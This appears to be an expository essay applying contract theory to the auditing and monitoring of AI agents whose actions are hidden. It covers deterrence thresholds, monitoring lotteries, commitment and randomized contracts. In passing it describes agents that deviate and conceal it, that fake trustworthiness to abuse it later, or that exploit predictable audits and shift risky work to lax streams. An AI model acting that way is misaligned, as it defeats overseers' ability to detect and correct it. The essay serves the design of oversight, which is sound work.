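# Random audits and monitoring lotteries for AI agents whose actions are hidden

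## Hidden actions, audits and the places where chance can enter

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies delegation in which one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, and sees the results but not everything the agent did to get them. Economists developed it to study employers and workers, or insurers and their customers. In 2026 several papers applied it to AI agents, meaning language models that use tools to work through long tasks with little supervision. For instance, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, ask whether a brand should pay for a marketing agent built on a generative model by the token, as customers mostly do now, or by what the campaign achieves.

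When the principal can't learn enough from results, it can pay for an audit, a check that may show what the agent did. In a random audit, the principal makes this check with some probability instead of always. A monitoring lottery randomizes how closely the principal will watch an agent over some period.

Suppose a developer runs a hundred streams of agent work across coding, research and customer tasks. Each stream produces one piece of work a day, and the developer's auditors have time to examine fifteen of them closely. The developer sees every finished product without an audit, but it does not see whether the coding agent ran the tests it reported or whether the customer agent opened files it had no reason to open.

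Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give several reasons why it is hard to monitor everything agents do. Each agent works from its own context window, the text a model can take in at once, and the supervisor does not automatically share it. An agent's written explanation may not match the computation behind its decision. A human may need longer to check a task than the agent took to do it, and a model acting as checker may be unable to fit everything the agents saw into its own context window. Better tools could ease some of these problems, but audits that take hours of expert time will stay scarce as long as the number of agents grows faster than the number of experts.

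Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. The principal cannot see the action, and the agent may gain by choosing one the principal does not want. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) separates this from adverse selection, in which the agent's type is hidden and was fixed before the two sides dealt with each other. Rauba and colleagues classify an AI agent that misbehaves now and conceals it as a case of moral hazard, and one that behaves well now to win trust it will later abuse as a case of adverse selection. Audits can also be used against hidden types. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies applicants who misreport their type to obtain a benefit. The developer with a hundred streams mostly faces hidden actions.

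Paying by results is the standard first answer to moral hazard. Dütting and colleagues give a small example in which an agent can do nothing, make a middling effort at a cost of 1, or make a high effort at a cost of 2. Middling effort is equally likely to produce an outcome worth 1 or 7 to the principal, while high effort produces the 7 five times in six. If the principal pays 3 for the top outcome and nothing otherwise, high effort earns the agent 2.5 on average, or 0.5 after costs. Middling effort also nets 0.5, and by convention the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor. The contract therefore meets the incentive constraint, which requires that the recommended action be at least as good for the agent as any other. It also meets the participation constraint, which requires that accepting the contract be at least as good for the agent as refusing it.

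This fails when careful and careless work look alike. Hermalin and Katz showed in 1991, in a result the same survey restates, that payments tied to outcomes can bring about an action only if no mixture of the other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes with less effort. For example, a coding agent that skips half its tests may deliver a patch that, at least at first, nobody can tell apart from the patch of an agent that runs them all. A bonus based on patches then can't reward the careful agent more than the careless one. An audit makes this possible by adding an observation that does depend on what the agent did.

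### How much auditing is enough

The usual way to reason about penalties goes back to Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offense when its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. The calculation for an AI agent has the same form.

Let the agent gain $g$ from a deviation that nobody catches, and lose $L$ if an audit catches it. Complying brings zero. The developer audits a given action with probability $p$, the audit rate, and an audit of a deviation detects it with probability $d$. The chance of getting caught is then $pd$, and deviating is worth

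$$(1-pd)\,g - pd\,L.$$

Deviation stops paying when this is zero or less, which rearranges to

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{g}{d\,(g+L)}.$$

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold, the lowest audit rate at which the agent no longer gains on average from deviating. With $g=1$, $L=3$ and a perfect audit ($d=1$), the threshold is 0.25. If the audit misses one deviation in five ($d=0.8$), it rises to about 0.31.

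The formula assumes that a caught agent forfeits the gain, as when the developer throws out the bad patch. In other models the offender keeps it. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010), a citizen with benefit $x$ offends if $x$ exceeds $pT$, where $T$ is the penalty. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the gain from misbehavior with the audit probability times the gap between two rewards. The versions agree if $T$, or the reward gap, equals $g+L$, the full difference between escaping detection and being caught. Readers comparing numbers across papers need to know which assumption each one uses. If the agent in the example kept its gain of 1 and still lost 3, the threshold would be a third instead of a quarter.

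No audit rate is enough when $d$ is below $g/(g+L)$, which here is one quarter, because the required audit probability would exceed one. If $d=0.2$, deviating earns $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ even when the developer audits every action. To deter deviation, the developer then has to make audits more likely to catch it or raise the loss to at least 4.

Combining weak signals can make audits sharper. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) includes a rule that restricts an agent if at least one of $n$ independent signals, such as logs or test results, is bad. For one type of deviation, each signal has a 2/5 chance of being bad, so the chance of a restriction is $1-(3/5)^n$. In the running case, the threshold is 0.63 with one signal and 0.32 with three.

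More signals also mean more false alarms, which the formula has so far ignored. Suppose an audit wrongly flags honest work with probability $f$, and the agent then loses $L$. This makes honesty less attractive and raises the threshold to $g/(d(g+L)-fL)$, which is about 0.34 when $d=0.8$ and $f=0.1$. An honest agent now expects to lose about 0.10 per action, so the participation constraint begins to matter, since a human contractor would want that much extra pay before signing.

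For an AI agent, gain and loss might mean reward during training or continued access after deployment. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive toward a behavior only when the training signal makes that behavior more likely, and that this requires no conscious reasoning about rewards. In *Blackwell Boundaries*, the loss is a restriction imposed by the principal, who sandboxes the agent, retrains it or revokes its permissions. Whether such losses change how deployed agents behave is an empirical question that can't be settled by the algebra.

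### Why the principal must bind itself

The threshold creates an incentive problem. Suppose the developer announces an audit rate of one quarter and every agent complies. Each audit then takes hours and finds nothing, so the developer would like to skip it. If the agents adjust their behavior to this incentive, the announcement deters none of them. The developer therefore needs commitment, the ability to bind itself in advance to an audit rule that it would later prefer not to follow.

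Agarwal and colleagues show the temptation to skip audits in a model where the auditor is itself a policy in training. Suppose the auditor gains 1 point for each catch and loses 0.2 for each audit, with no extra penalty for a false alarm. Auditing then lowers its expected reward once more than 80% of the answers are honest. Stronger penalties on the agent make this worse because they increase honesty and leave the auditor with less to find.

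Without commitment, the two sides play an inspection game. The study of these games began with arms control in the 1960s, according to Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) sets out the standard version, in which the only equilibrium has both sides randomizing, so some violation always remains. Commitment removes that violation without extra inspections, at least in the games that von Stengel (2016) solves in *Recursive inspection games*. The inspector commits to the same random schedule it would have used without commitment, and the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain, rather than randomizing.

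The agent also has to know about the commitment. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a study of agents that game a classifier, an audit gives a clear threshold when the auditor commits to it and agents can see its rate. When inspection is hidden or uncommitted, agents respond to the rate they expect, which may be lower than the true one.

### Three different draws

"Random auditing" can refer to a draw of which action the auditor checks, of which monitoring regime an agent works under, or of the pay or penalty that follows. People run these together, and the confusion does damage, because they need opposite things from the agent's information. (An AI agent "knows" something here if it is in the agent's context, or if training has shaped the agent's behavior around it.)

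When the developer randomly chooses which action to audit, the agent should know the odds of an audit but must not know which action was chosen. If one action in four is audited and the agent can foresee which one, it will behave on that action and deviate on the other three. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats predictable audits as equivalent to none for an agent that games the system, so its audit scheduler randomizes assignments.

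A monitoring regime is the audit rate and the penalties that apply to an agent during some period. When the developer chooses the regime by lottery, the agent must see the result before it acts. Eeckhout and colleagues explain why with an example of a hundred citizens, half of whom never offend and half of whom offend unless they are certain to get caught. The police can check fifty people. If they pick the fifty at random, nobody is certain to get caught, so half the population offends. If they announce that they will check all fifty brown-eyed citizens and no blue-eyed ones, only the twenty-five would-be offenders with blue eyes offend. The crime rate falls from a half to a quarter with the same number of checks. Eye color is unrelated to criminality in the example and serves only as a visible way to hold the lottery.

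If the police had kept the result secret, every citizen would have responded to the average level of monitoring, and the gain would have vanished. It would also vanish if citizens could change their eye color, just as the developer would lose the gain if an agent could move its risky work from a strict stream to a lax one.

The two draws can be nested. For example, an agent can know that it is in a strict regime with an audit rate of one quarter but not know which of today's actions the auditor will inspect.

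The draw of pay or penalty comes after the agent has acted, so the agent knows only the odds when it chooses. In the running case, a certain loss of 3 and a coin flip between losing 0 and losing 6 give the same threshold, because the formula depends only on the average. An agent that dislikes risk would prefer the certain loss, so the principal would usually have to compensate it for the coin flip. Arnott and Stiglitz (1988), in *Randomization with Asymmetric Information*, prove for an insurance model that such a draw never helps when the burden of effort is subtracted from the utility of money. In other cases it can help, if the added risk induces enough extra effort to outweigh the harm of bearing it. Economists call a draw after the action ex post and a draw before it ex ante. Kwon, Fellingham and Newman (1984), in *Ex Ante Randomization in Agency Models*, found conditions on tastes and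 technology that rule out any benefit from an ex post draw of the fee schedule but still allow a benefit from an ex ante one.

### Gaps in the curve, and how mixing fills them

The example of the brown-eyed citizens can be described geometrically, using convex sets. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex, but a crescent is not, because the line between its tips passes outside it.

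The developer can plot the audit rate on the horizontal axis and the share of streams in which the agent complies on the vertical axis. If every stream has $g=1$, $L=3$ and $d=1$, the curve is zero until the audit rate reaches one quarter, where it jumps to one and stays there. The set of points on or below the curve is not convex, because it contains both the origin, where nobody audits and nobody complies, and the top of the jump, but the line between them passes outside the set.

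A regime lottery reaches that line. If the developer audits a share $w$ of its streams at a rate of one quarter and does not audit the rest, the average audit rate is $w/4$ and the share that complies is $w$. As $w$ goes from zero to one, these points trace the line. Convexification means adding all such mixtures to the set. The upper edge of the enlarged set is the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the original one. Here it rises in a straight line to the top of the jump and is then level. The developer's fifteen audits a day make an average rate of 0.15, at which the envelope gives a compliance share of 0.6, compared with zero if the audits are spread evenly.

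Eeckhout and colleagues plot the same graph with crime on the vertical axis, which turns it upside down, and describe crackdowns as a way to "iron out" the inward bumps. They also prove that the police never need more than two groups, however propensities to offend are distributed. This is plausible because any point on the envelope lies either on the original curve or on a straight line between two of its points. Arnott and Stiglitz likewise find that an insurer needs no more than two policies when it picks one at random before the customer chooses how much care to take.

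Whether the developer gains by choosing between audit regimes at random depends on the shape of the compliance curve. If the hundred agents differed in what they stood to gain, compliance might rise smoothly with the audit rate, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. That curve is concave, so it is its own concave envelope, and choosing regimes at random would gain the developer nothing.

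## Why a random contract can beat every fixed one

Lotteries over audit regimes helped the developer because compliance jumps at the deterrence threshold. Contracts that pay by results can produce the same kind of jump even without audits, and most of the theory of lotteries deals with such contracts.

Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its pay, minus 0.5 if it makes an effort. Its work succeeds with probability 0.8 if it makes an effort and 0.3 if it doesn't. Success is worth 2 to the principal and failure is worth 0. The principal sees only whether the work succeeded.

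Effort raises the chance of success by 0.5 and lowers the agent's utility by 0.5, so the agent works only if the square root of its pay is at least 1 higher after a success than after a failure. A contract that pays 1 for success and 0 for failure meets this incentive constraint, and so does one that pays 4 for success and 1 for failure. The average of the two contracts pays 2.5 for success and 0.5 for failure. The square roots of these payments are about 1.58 and 0.71, which differ by only 0.87, so the agent stops working. The set of contracts that meet the constraint is therefore not convex, because the average of two contracts in the set can fall outside it.

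This problem arises because the utility function is curved. In *Pareto Optima and Competitive Equilibria with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, Prescott and Townsend (1984) trace the same problem in an insurance model to the same cause, and they solve it by letting the principal choose probabilities instead of amounts. Suppose the principal tosses a fair coin after the work is done to decide which of the two contracts applies. The expected root is then 1.5 after a success and 0.5 after a failure, so the difference is 1 again and the agent works. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, however curved utility is in money, so any mixture of two workable lotteries is also workable.

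This coin doesn't save the principal money. It pays 2.5 on average after a success and 0.5 after a failure, while fixed payments of 2.25 and 0.25 would give the agent the same expected square roots. This agrees with Arnott and Stiglitz's result on draws made after the action. If we describe a contract by the square roots of its two payments instead of the payments themselves, the incentive constraint becomes a straight line, and the set of contracts that induce effort is convex after all. A lottery can therefore help here only if it mixes contracts that induce effort with contracts that don't.

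### From Myerson to Arnott and Stiglitz

Myerson gave lotteries a general form in 1982. In his model, as Gan, Han and colleagues (2022) restate it in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, the agent has a hidden type as well as a hidden action. The principal also has moves, such as which contract to offer. For each type the agent might report, the principal announces a probability for every pair of a move and a recommended action. The agent then reports a type, and the principal draws a pair using the probabilities for that type. The agent sees the principal's move and is free to take any action.

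Myerson proved that the principal loses nothing by considering only schemes under which the agent does best by reporting truthfully and following the recommendation. Under any more complicated scheme, the agent would still choose some report and some action, and the principal can work out that choice and recommend it directly. The unknowns are then probabilities, and the principal's expected payoff and the agent's constraints are linear in them. With finitely many types, moves and actions, finding the best scheme is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

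Gan and colleagues add that the principal never needs more than one contract for each type and recommended action if the agent's payoff is a straight-line function of the contract and the principal's is concave. The principal can replace two contracts that come with the same recommendation with their average, which leaves the agent as willing to obey and the principal at least as well off. The example above meets both conditions once its contracts are written in terms of roots, so the best lottery there uses at most one contract that recommends effort and one that doesn't.

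Prescott and Townsend brought lotteries into the theory of markets. In their moral-hazard economy, many identical agents can lower their risk of a loss by taking costly care. A first lottery assigns each agent a level of care $a$, and a second settles its consumption $c$, which may depend on the outcome $z$ (loss or no loss). Let $x(c,z,a)$ be the probability of the whole combination, $\theta(z|a)$ the chance of outcome $z$ under care $a$, and $U(c,a)$ the agent's utility. The agent takes the assigned care if, for every alternative $a'$,

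$$\sum_{c,z} U(c,a)\,x(c,z,a)\;\ge\;\sum_{c,z} U(c,a')\,\frac{\theta(z|a')}{\theta(z|a)}\,x(c,z,a).$$

The fraction on the right adjusts the probability of each outcome to what it would be if the agent secretly switched to $a'$. Each pair of $a$ and $a'$ has one such constraint, and each constraint is linear in $x$, so the set of workable lotteries is convex. Because there are so many agents, the probability of a level of care is also the share of agents who take it, and the lottery adds no risk to the economy as a whole. Prescott and Townsend could therefore apply the standard proofs that competitive equilibria exist and are efficient.

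In 1988 Arnott and Stiglitz added the distinction between a draw before the agent acts and a draw afterwards.

### Accept, draw, act

*A Lagrangian Approach to Optimal Randomization* (Shen, Kübler and colleagues, 2025) describes the order of moves in a textbook contract problem. The principal commits to a lottery in which each possible result is a recommended action paired with a pay schedule. The agent accepts or refuses. If the agent accepts, the principal draws a result and shows it to the agent, who then acts and is paid according to the outcome.

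The agent accepts the lottery before it knows which contract will be drawn, so the participation constraint has to hold only on average, and a generous contract can make up for a poor one. But the agent acts after it sees the draw, so the incentive constraint must hold separately for every action the principal might recommend, however unlikely the recommendation. If the agent draws a contract that rewards the recommended effort too little, it won't make the effort, even if another contract in the lottery would have rewarded it well.

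### A fair coin between two contracts

Suppose the agent in the example refuses any offer that gives it an expected utility below 0.59. Let $U$ be the utility the principal promises.

If the principal doesn't want effort, it should pay a flat amount, since any variation would only expose the agent to risk. A payment of $U^2$ gives the agent utility $U$. Expected output is $0.3\times 2=0.6$, so the profit is

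$$0.6-U^2.$$

If the principal wants effort, the two roots should differ by exactly 1, because a wider spread would add risk for no purpose. Their average has to be $U+0.5$ to cover both the promise and the cost of effort. Roots of $U+0.7$ after a success and $U-0.3$ after a failure do both (as long as $U$ is at least 0.3, since a root can't be negative). Expected pay is the average of the squared roots, which equals the square of their average plus their variance, and the variance is $0.8\times 0.2=0.16$. Expected output is 1.6, so the profit is

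$$1.6-(U+0.5)^2-0.16.$$

The principal pays the extra 0.16 because effort is hidden. If it could see effort, it would pay a flat amount and save the 0.16.

At $U=0.59$ both formulas give a profit of 0.2519. For lower promises the contract with effort earns more, and for higher promises the contract without effort does, because an agent that is already well paid needs more money to make up for the same effort. The best fixed profit is the higher of the two curves. Its slope changes from $-2.18$ to $-1.18$ where they cross, so it has a convex kink, a corner that points downward. A straight line drawn across this corner lies above both curves.

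The principal can reach that line by tossing a fair coin between a contract with effort at $U=0.34$ and one without effort at $U=0.84$.

| Contract | Agent's utility | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no effort | 0.59 | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.252 |
| Fixed, effort | 0.59 | 1.664 | 0.084 | 0.252 |
| Coin shows heads: effort | 0.34 | 1.082 | 0.002 | 0.734 |
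| Coin shows tails: no effort | 0.84 | 0.706 | 0.706 | −0.106 |
| Average over the coin | 0.59 | | | 0.314 |

The agent still expects 0.59, so it accepts. If the coin lands heads, working gives it $0.8\times 1.04+0.2\times 0.04-0.5=0.34$, and shirking gives it $0.3\times 1.04+0.7\times 0.04=0.34$. The agent is indifferent, and by the usual convention an indifferent agent works. If the coin lands tails, it has nothing to gain from effort. The principal earns about a quarter more than under the best fixed contract.

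The gain comes from lower expected pay. The average root of the agent's pay has to be 1.09 under the fixed contract with effort and 0.59 under the one without. With the coin, the agent works half the time and effort lowers its utility by 0.25 on average, so the average root has to be 0.84. The agent gets that average whichever way the coin lands. Each extra unit of utility takes more money than the last, so a steady 0.84 is cheaper than half a chance each of 1.09 and 0.59. The squares average 0.7056 for the steady 0.84 and 0.7681 for the even split. The difference of 0.0625 is the whole gain, because the coin has the same expected output and the same cost of risk as an even split between the two fixed contracts.

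A random contract can still beat every fixed one when effort isn't all or nothing. Let the agent choose any level of effort $e$ between 0 and 1, at a cost of $0.5e$ and with a success probability of $0.3+0.5e$. If the principal could see effort, then at $U=0.59$ it would ask for $e=0.82$, pay a flat 1 and earn 0.42. No lottery would improve on this, because the profit is concave in $U$ and $e$ together. That contract fails when effort is hidden, because the agent makes no effort if the roots differ by less than 1. To get any effort, the principal has to impose the full spread, with all its risk. The best fixed contracts at $U=0.59$ are then the same two as before, and the coin still adds 0.0625, a gain that here comes entirely from the incentive constraint.

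Like a regime lottery, the coin fails if the principal hides the result until the work is done. The agent then faces the average contract, which has roots of 0.94 after a success and 0.44 after a failure. These differ by only 0.5, so the agent never works, and the principal's profit drops to about 0.08.

The coin also fails if the agent can leave after seeing the result. An agent that draws heads gets 0.34, less than the 0.59 it could have had by refusing at the start, so it would rather leave. To keep it, the principal would have to offer at least 0.59 on both sides of the coin, and no contract that does so earns the principal more than 0.252. An AI agent may not have a comparable alternative to leave for.

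### When lotteries add nothing

As with a smooth compliance curve, a lottery adds nothing where the best profit from a fixed contract is concave in the utility the principal promises. In the example, the line across the corner has a slope of $-1.68$ and touches the curve with effort at a promise of 0.34 and the curve without effort at 0.84. (The 1.68 is the Lagrange multiplier on the participation constraint, the rate at which profit falls as the principal promises the agent more utility.) Outside this range the principal should use a fixed contract. Inside it, a lottery's gain is the square of the distance to the nearer end. This gain can be very small. It is about 0.012 at a promise of 0.45 and reaches its maximum of 0.0625 at the corner.

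A fixed contract can be optimal even when the problem looks non-convex. Prescott and Townsend allowed lotteries in an insurance market where customers know their own risk and insurers don't. The incentive constraints there are as curved as in the moral-hazard case, but no efficient arrangement randomizes a customer's consumption once it is known whether that customer has suffered a loss.

For problems with smooth functions, Gauthier and Laroque (2014), in *On the value of randomization*, give an exact test of whether a small random deviation can improve on a fixed optimum. The principal chooses a vector $x$ to maximize $f(x)$ subject to constraints $g_n(x)\ge 0$. The Lagrangian adds the constraints to the objective, each weighted by its multiplier:

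$$\mathcal{L}(x,\lambda)=f(x)+\sum_n \lambda_n g_n(x).$$

Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the Lagrangian $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $x$ at a fixed local optimum $x^*$. Suppose $H$ has full rank, the gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent, and the constraints in the random problem need to hold only on average. Then a small random deviation improves on $x^*$ if and only if $H$ has a positive eigenvalue, meaning that $\mathcal{L}$ curves upward in some direction.

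The proof constructs the lottery. Let $v$ be a direction in which the Lagrangian curves upward. The principal tosses a fair coin to choose between $x^*+tv+\beta(t)$ and $x^*-tv+\beta(t)$, where $t$ is a small step and $\beta(t)$ is a much smaller correction that keeps the constraints satisfied on average. The principal gains approximately $\tfrac12 t^2\,v'Hv$, which is positive.

A fixed choice can't move along $v$ because that would break a binding constraint. The coin breaks the constraint on one side and leaves slack on the other. These effects cancel to first order, so only the curvature is left. Suppose $x$ hours of inspection bring a benefit of $x^2$, and average hours can't exceed 1. The best fixed choice is 1 hour, with a benefit of 1. A fair coin flip between 0.9 and 1.1 hours takes the same time on average and brings an average benefit of 1.01. If the limit had to hold after every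 draw, the 1.1-hour inspection would be ruled out and the gain would disappear. Gauthier and Laroque make the general point that randomization has no value if every constraint must hold after every draw.

They then apply the test to moral hazard. Suppose the principal is risk-neutral and wants effort $h$, and the only tempting deviation is $i$. Let $\rho$ and $\lambda$ be the multipliers on the participation and incentive constraints, $p_h$ and $p_i$ the chances of some outcome under the two actions, and $v_h$ and $v_i$ the agent's utility of pay. Noise in the pay for that outcome helps if and only if

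$$(\rho+\lambda)\,v_h''-\lambda\,\frac{p_i}{p_h}\,v_i''>0.$$

The first term is negative because noise hurts an obedient agent that dislikes risk, and the principal has to compensate it. The second is positive because noise also makes the deviation less attractive. Noise therefore helps most in pay for outcomes that are common after a deviation, and it helps only if the agent dislikes risk more when it deviates than when it obeys. If effort is subtracted from the utility of pay, then $v_h$ and $v_i$ have the same derivatives. The first-order condition for pay makes the combined weight $\rho+\lambda-\lambda p_i/p_h$ equal to $1/v'$, so the left-hand side becomes $v''/v'$, which is negative for any agent that dislikes risk. Small amounts of noise then always cost the principal money.

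An example in Prescott and Townsend shows how randomness can help when attitudes to risk differ, although the hidden information is a household's taste for work rather than its actions. Both types of household value consumption equally. Working $l$ hours lowers utility by $l$ for the first type and by $l^2/3$ for the second. With full information, everyone would consume the same amount, the first type would work half an hour and the second an hour and a half (in the model's units). But if types are hidden, the second type would claim to be the first. Suppose the planner instead asks the first type to work 4.5 hours with probability one in nine and not at all otherwise. The first type is equally well off, since it still works half an hour on average. The second type's expected utility loss from this lottery would be $\tfrac19\times 4.5^2/3=0.75$, the same as from working an hour and a half,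 so it no longer gains by lying. The lottery reaches the full-information outcome, which no fixed assignment can.

The agent in the two-contract example has no such difference in attitude, and Gauthier and Laroque's test correctly rules out any gain from small noise in its pay. The coin still helps the principal because it switches the agent from effort to no effort, and the pay schedule changes abruptly at the switch. Near a kink, even a coin toss between promises of 0.58 with effort and 0.60 without earns 0.2568, which is 0.0049 more than the best fixed contract. When the step is this small, the gain is roughly proportional to the step, whereas on a smooth curve it is proportional to the step squared. A principal that tried only small changes to the pay schedule would conclude that its contract was the best available and miss a gain of a quarter.

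### Unknown actions and gaming

So far the principal has known everything the agent could do. A developer usually doesn't, and randomizing can also protect against shortcuts the developer hasn't thought of. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studies a risk-neutral principal that knows only some of a risk-neutral agent's actions and judges each contract by its worst case over all the others that might exist. Payments to the agent can't be negative. Carroll (2015) showed that the best fixed contract in this setting is linear, meaning it pays the agent a constant share of output.

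Suppose the principal knows of one action, which produces 1 on average and costs the agent 0.25. If the contract gives the agent half of the output, the agent nets 0.25 from this action. In the worst case, the agent also has a free action that produces only 0.5. This action also earns the agent 0.25, and it leaves the principal with 0.25. No other fixed contract guarantees the principal more.

Suppose the principal now draws a share of 0.4 with probability 4/7 and a share of 0.6 with probability 3/7. The worst free action at a share of 0.4 produces 0.375, but the agent prefers the known action when the share is 0.6. A free action that the agent would choose at 0.6 must produce at least 0.583, so it hurts the principal less at 0.4. No set of hidden actions is the worst for both shares at once, so the guarantee rises to 0.30.

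Kambhampati and colleagues prove that the best lottery uses only linear contracts, drawn from a continuous range of shares, and that the gain can be arbitrarily large relative to the best fixed contract. The agent sees its share before it acts and doesn't need to know there was a lottery. The principal doesn't need to commit to the lottery, since every share in the range does equally well against the worst case. But the lottery helps only if the agent's possible actions are settled before the draw. If an adversary could tailor new shortcuts to the share drawn, the principal's guarantee would fall to 0.25, the same as with the best fixed contract.

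Randomization can also discourage gaming, in which an agent uses its better knowledge of the work to do well on what is measured while neglecting the rest of the job. *Gaming and Strategic Ambiguity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2009) considers an agent that divides its effort between two tasks and privately knows which it finds easier. The principal wants effort on both. If a fixed linear contract rewards the tasks equally, each type of agent puts all its effort into its easier task. Tilting the rewards to correct one type makes the imbalance worse for the other.

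The principal can instead announce that it will pay for only one of the tasks, chosen by a coin toss. The agent must act before it sees the result, as with a random choice of which action to audit. An agent that dislikes risk then spreads its effort across the tasks to insure itself against the toss. The scheme depends on this dislike of risk, because a risk-neutral agent would expect the same average reward for each task and keep doing the easier one.

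However, a random contract makes the agent bear more risk for the same total effort, and the principal has to pay the agent for that risk. Ederer and colleagues find that random schemes beat the best fixed one in certain settings if the two tasks complement each other strongly enough for the principal. One such setting is when the agent only very slightly prefers one task to the other. If the agent has no preference, so that the principal has nothing to learn about it, random schemes never beat the best fixed one.

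### Whether a best contract exists

Lotteries can also help when a principal could keep improving its contract without ever reaching a best one. This can happen when the sequence of improving contracts has no limit among the contracts the principal is allowed to use, and allowing mixtures can supply that limit. For example, if an agent alternates between two actions faster and faster, its behavior approaches an even mixture of the two rather than any fixed action.

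*Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems* proves in this way that a best mechanism exists under general conditions, for both hidden types and hidden actions, and gives conditions under which the principal doesn't need to randomize. Kršek and Possamaï (2023), in *Randomisation with moral hazard*, extend the idea to continuous time, where the agent adjusts its action at every moment. The usual method, solving a partial differential equation, often fails when the contract must respect limits, such as a final payment that is never negative and never exceeds the value of the project. They let the agent randomize its actions and prove that a best contract exists even under such limits. Their proof first covers a relaxed version of the problem, then extends to the original if the setting contains enough independent randomness for the agent to use.

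## How Lagrangian duality computes the best lottery

The fair coin in the two-contract example came from drawing a straight line across a corner in a graph. A principal with dozens of possible actions and a constraint for every tempting deviation can't find its best lottery that way. It could write the problem as a linear program with a probability for every combination of action and pay, but a fine grid of actions and payments can make the program too large for a computer's memory. Shen and colleagues compute the best lottery by repeatedly solving only for fixed contracts, while adjusting the Lagrange multipliers on the constraints.

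### The fixed problem and the lottery problem

Let $a$ be the recommended action, chosen from a finite set, and let $c$ be the pay schedule, which lists a payment for each outcome. The fixed problem is

$$\max_{a,c} f(a,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(a,c)\le 0,\qquad h_j(a,c)\le 0.$$

The function $f$ is the principal's expected payoff. Each $g_i$ and $h_j$ measures how far the contract violates a constraint, and a negative value means the constraint has slack. For the participation constraint, $g$ is the utility the agent requires minus the utility the contract gives it. For an incentive constraint, $h_j$ is the agent's utility from deviation $j$ minus its utility from obeying.

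In the lottery problem the principal chooses a probability $x(a,c)$ for every pair:

$$\max_{x} \sum_{a,c} f(a,c)\,x(a,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a,c} g_i(a,c)\,x(a,c)\le 0,\qquad \sum_{c} h_j(a,c)\,x(a,c)\le 0\ \text{ for every } a.$$

(If pay can vary continuously, integrals replace the sums over $c$.)

The $g$ constraints sum over all actions and pay schedules, so they need to hold only on average. The $h$ constraints sum over pay schedules alone, so they must hold separately for each recommended action. Participation is a $g$ constraint because the agent accepts before the draw, and incentives are $h$ constraints because it acts after the draw. If two pay schedules come with the same recommendation, the incentive constraint applies to their average. This assumes that the agent can't tell which of the two it has until it has acted.

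The modeler has to decide which constraints belong in $g$ and which in $h$. If the modeler puts the incentive constraints in $g$, the computer may return a lottery that the agent would not obey. If the modeler puts the participation constraint in $h$, the gain from the coin in the two-contract example disappears. A resource limit can be a $g$ constraint when many similar agents share the resource, such as a developer's audit hours.

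### Prices in place of constraints

The Lagrangian of the fixed problem is

$$\mathcal{L}(a,c;\lambda,\gamma)=f(a,c)-\sum_i\lambda_i\,g_i(a,c)-\sum_j\gamma_{j,a}\,h_j(a,c).$$

The multipliers $\lambda_i$ and $\gamma_{j,a}$ can't be negative. The principal may now break a constraint, but each unit of violation lowers its objective by that constraint's multiplier, and each unit of slack raises it by the same amount. Each incentive constraint has a separate multiplier for every recommended action, hence the subscript $a$.

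For given multipliers $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, let $V(\lambda,\gamma)$ be the highest value of $\mathcal{L}$ that any single contract reaches. $V$ is at least the payoff of the best fixed contract, because that contract satisfies every constraint and so incurs no penalty in $\mathcal{L}$. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that minimize $V$. The duality gap is this minimum minus the payoff of the best fixed contract.

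In the two-contract example, the profit formulas already account for incentives, so only the participation constraint needs a price. Let the price be 1.68. The best contract with effort promises the agent 0.34, which is 0.25 less than the required 0.59. It earns 0.734, and subtracting a fine of $1.68\times 0.25=0.42$ leaves 0.314. The best contract without effort promises 0.84, which is 0.25 more than required. It loses 0.106, and adding a bonus of 0.42 also gives 0.314. Any lower price makes the contract with effort worth more than 0.314, and any higher price does the same for the contract without effort, so 0.314 is the smallest possible $V$. The principal earned the same amount with the coin. The best fixed contract earned 0.252, so the duality gap, which equals the gain from randomizing, is 0.0625.

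### Why the two values agree

Shen and colleagues prove that this always happens, provided suitable prices exist:

$$\text{value of the best lottery}\;=\;\min_{\lambda,\gamma\ge 0}\ \max_{a,c}\ \mathcal{L}(a,c;\lambda,\gamma).$$

The payoff, fines and bonuses of a lottery are averages over the contracts it might draw, so at any given prices, the Lagrangian of the lottery is the average of $\mathcal{L}$ over those contracts. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the best lottery does exactly as well as the best single contract at those prices, and a lottery does this well only if every contract it might draw maximizes $\mathcal{L}$. Since this is true at all prices, the lottery problem and the fixed problem have the same dual.

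We still need to show that the lottery problem itself has no duality gap. A lottery that meets the constraints incurs no net penalty, so its Lagrangian is at least its expected payoff for any nonnegative multipliers. The dual value therefore can't be lower than the expected payoff of the best lottery.

$V$ can't be higher than the best lottery's expected payoff either, because the lottery problem is linear. When the principal mixes two lotteries, their payoffs and their constraint violations mix in the same proportions. The curve of the best achievable payoff against the amount of violation allowed is therefore concave, and a straight line can touch it from above where no violation is allowed. The slopes of that line are the prices we need. At those prices, the best lottery maximizes the Lagrangian, and every constraint with a positive price holds with equality. The fines and bonuses are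 then zero, so $V$ equals the lottery's expected payoff.

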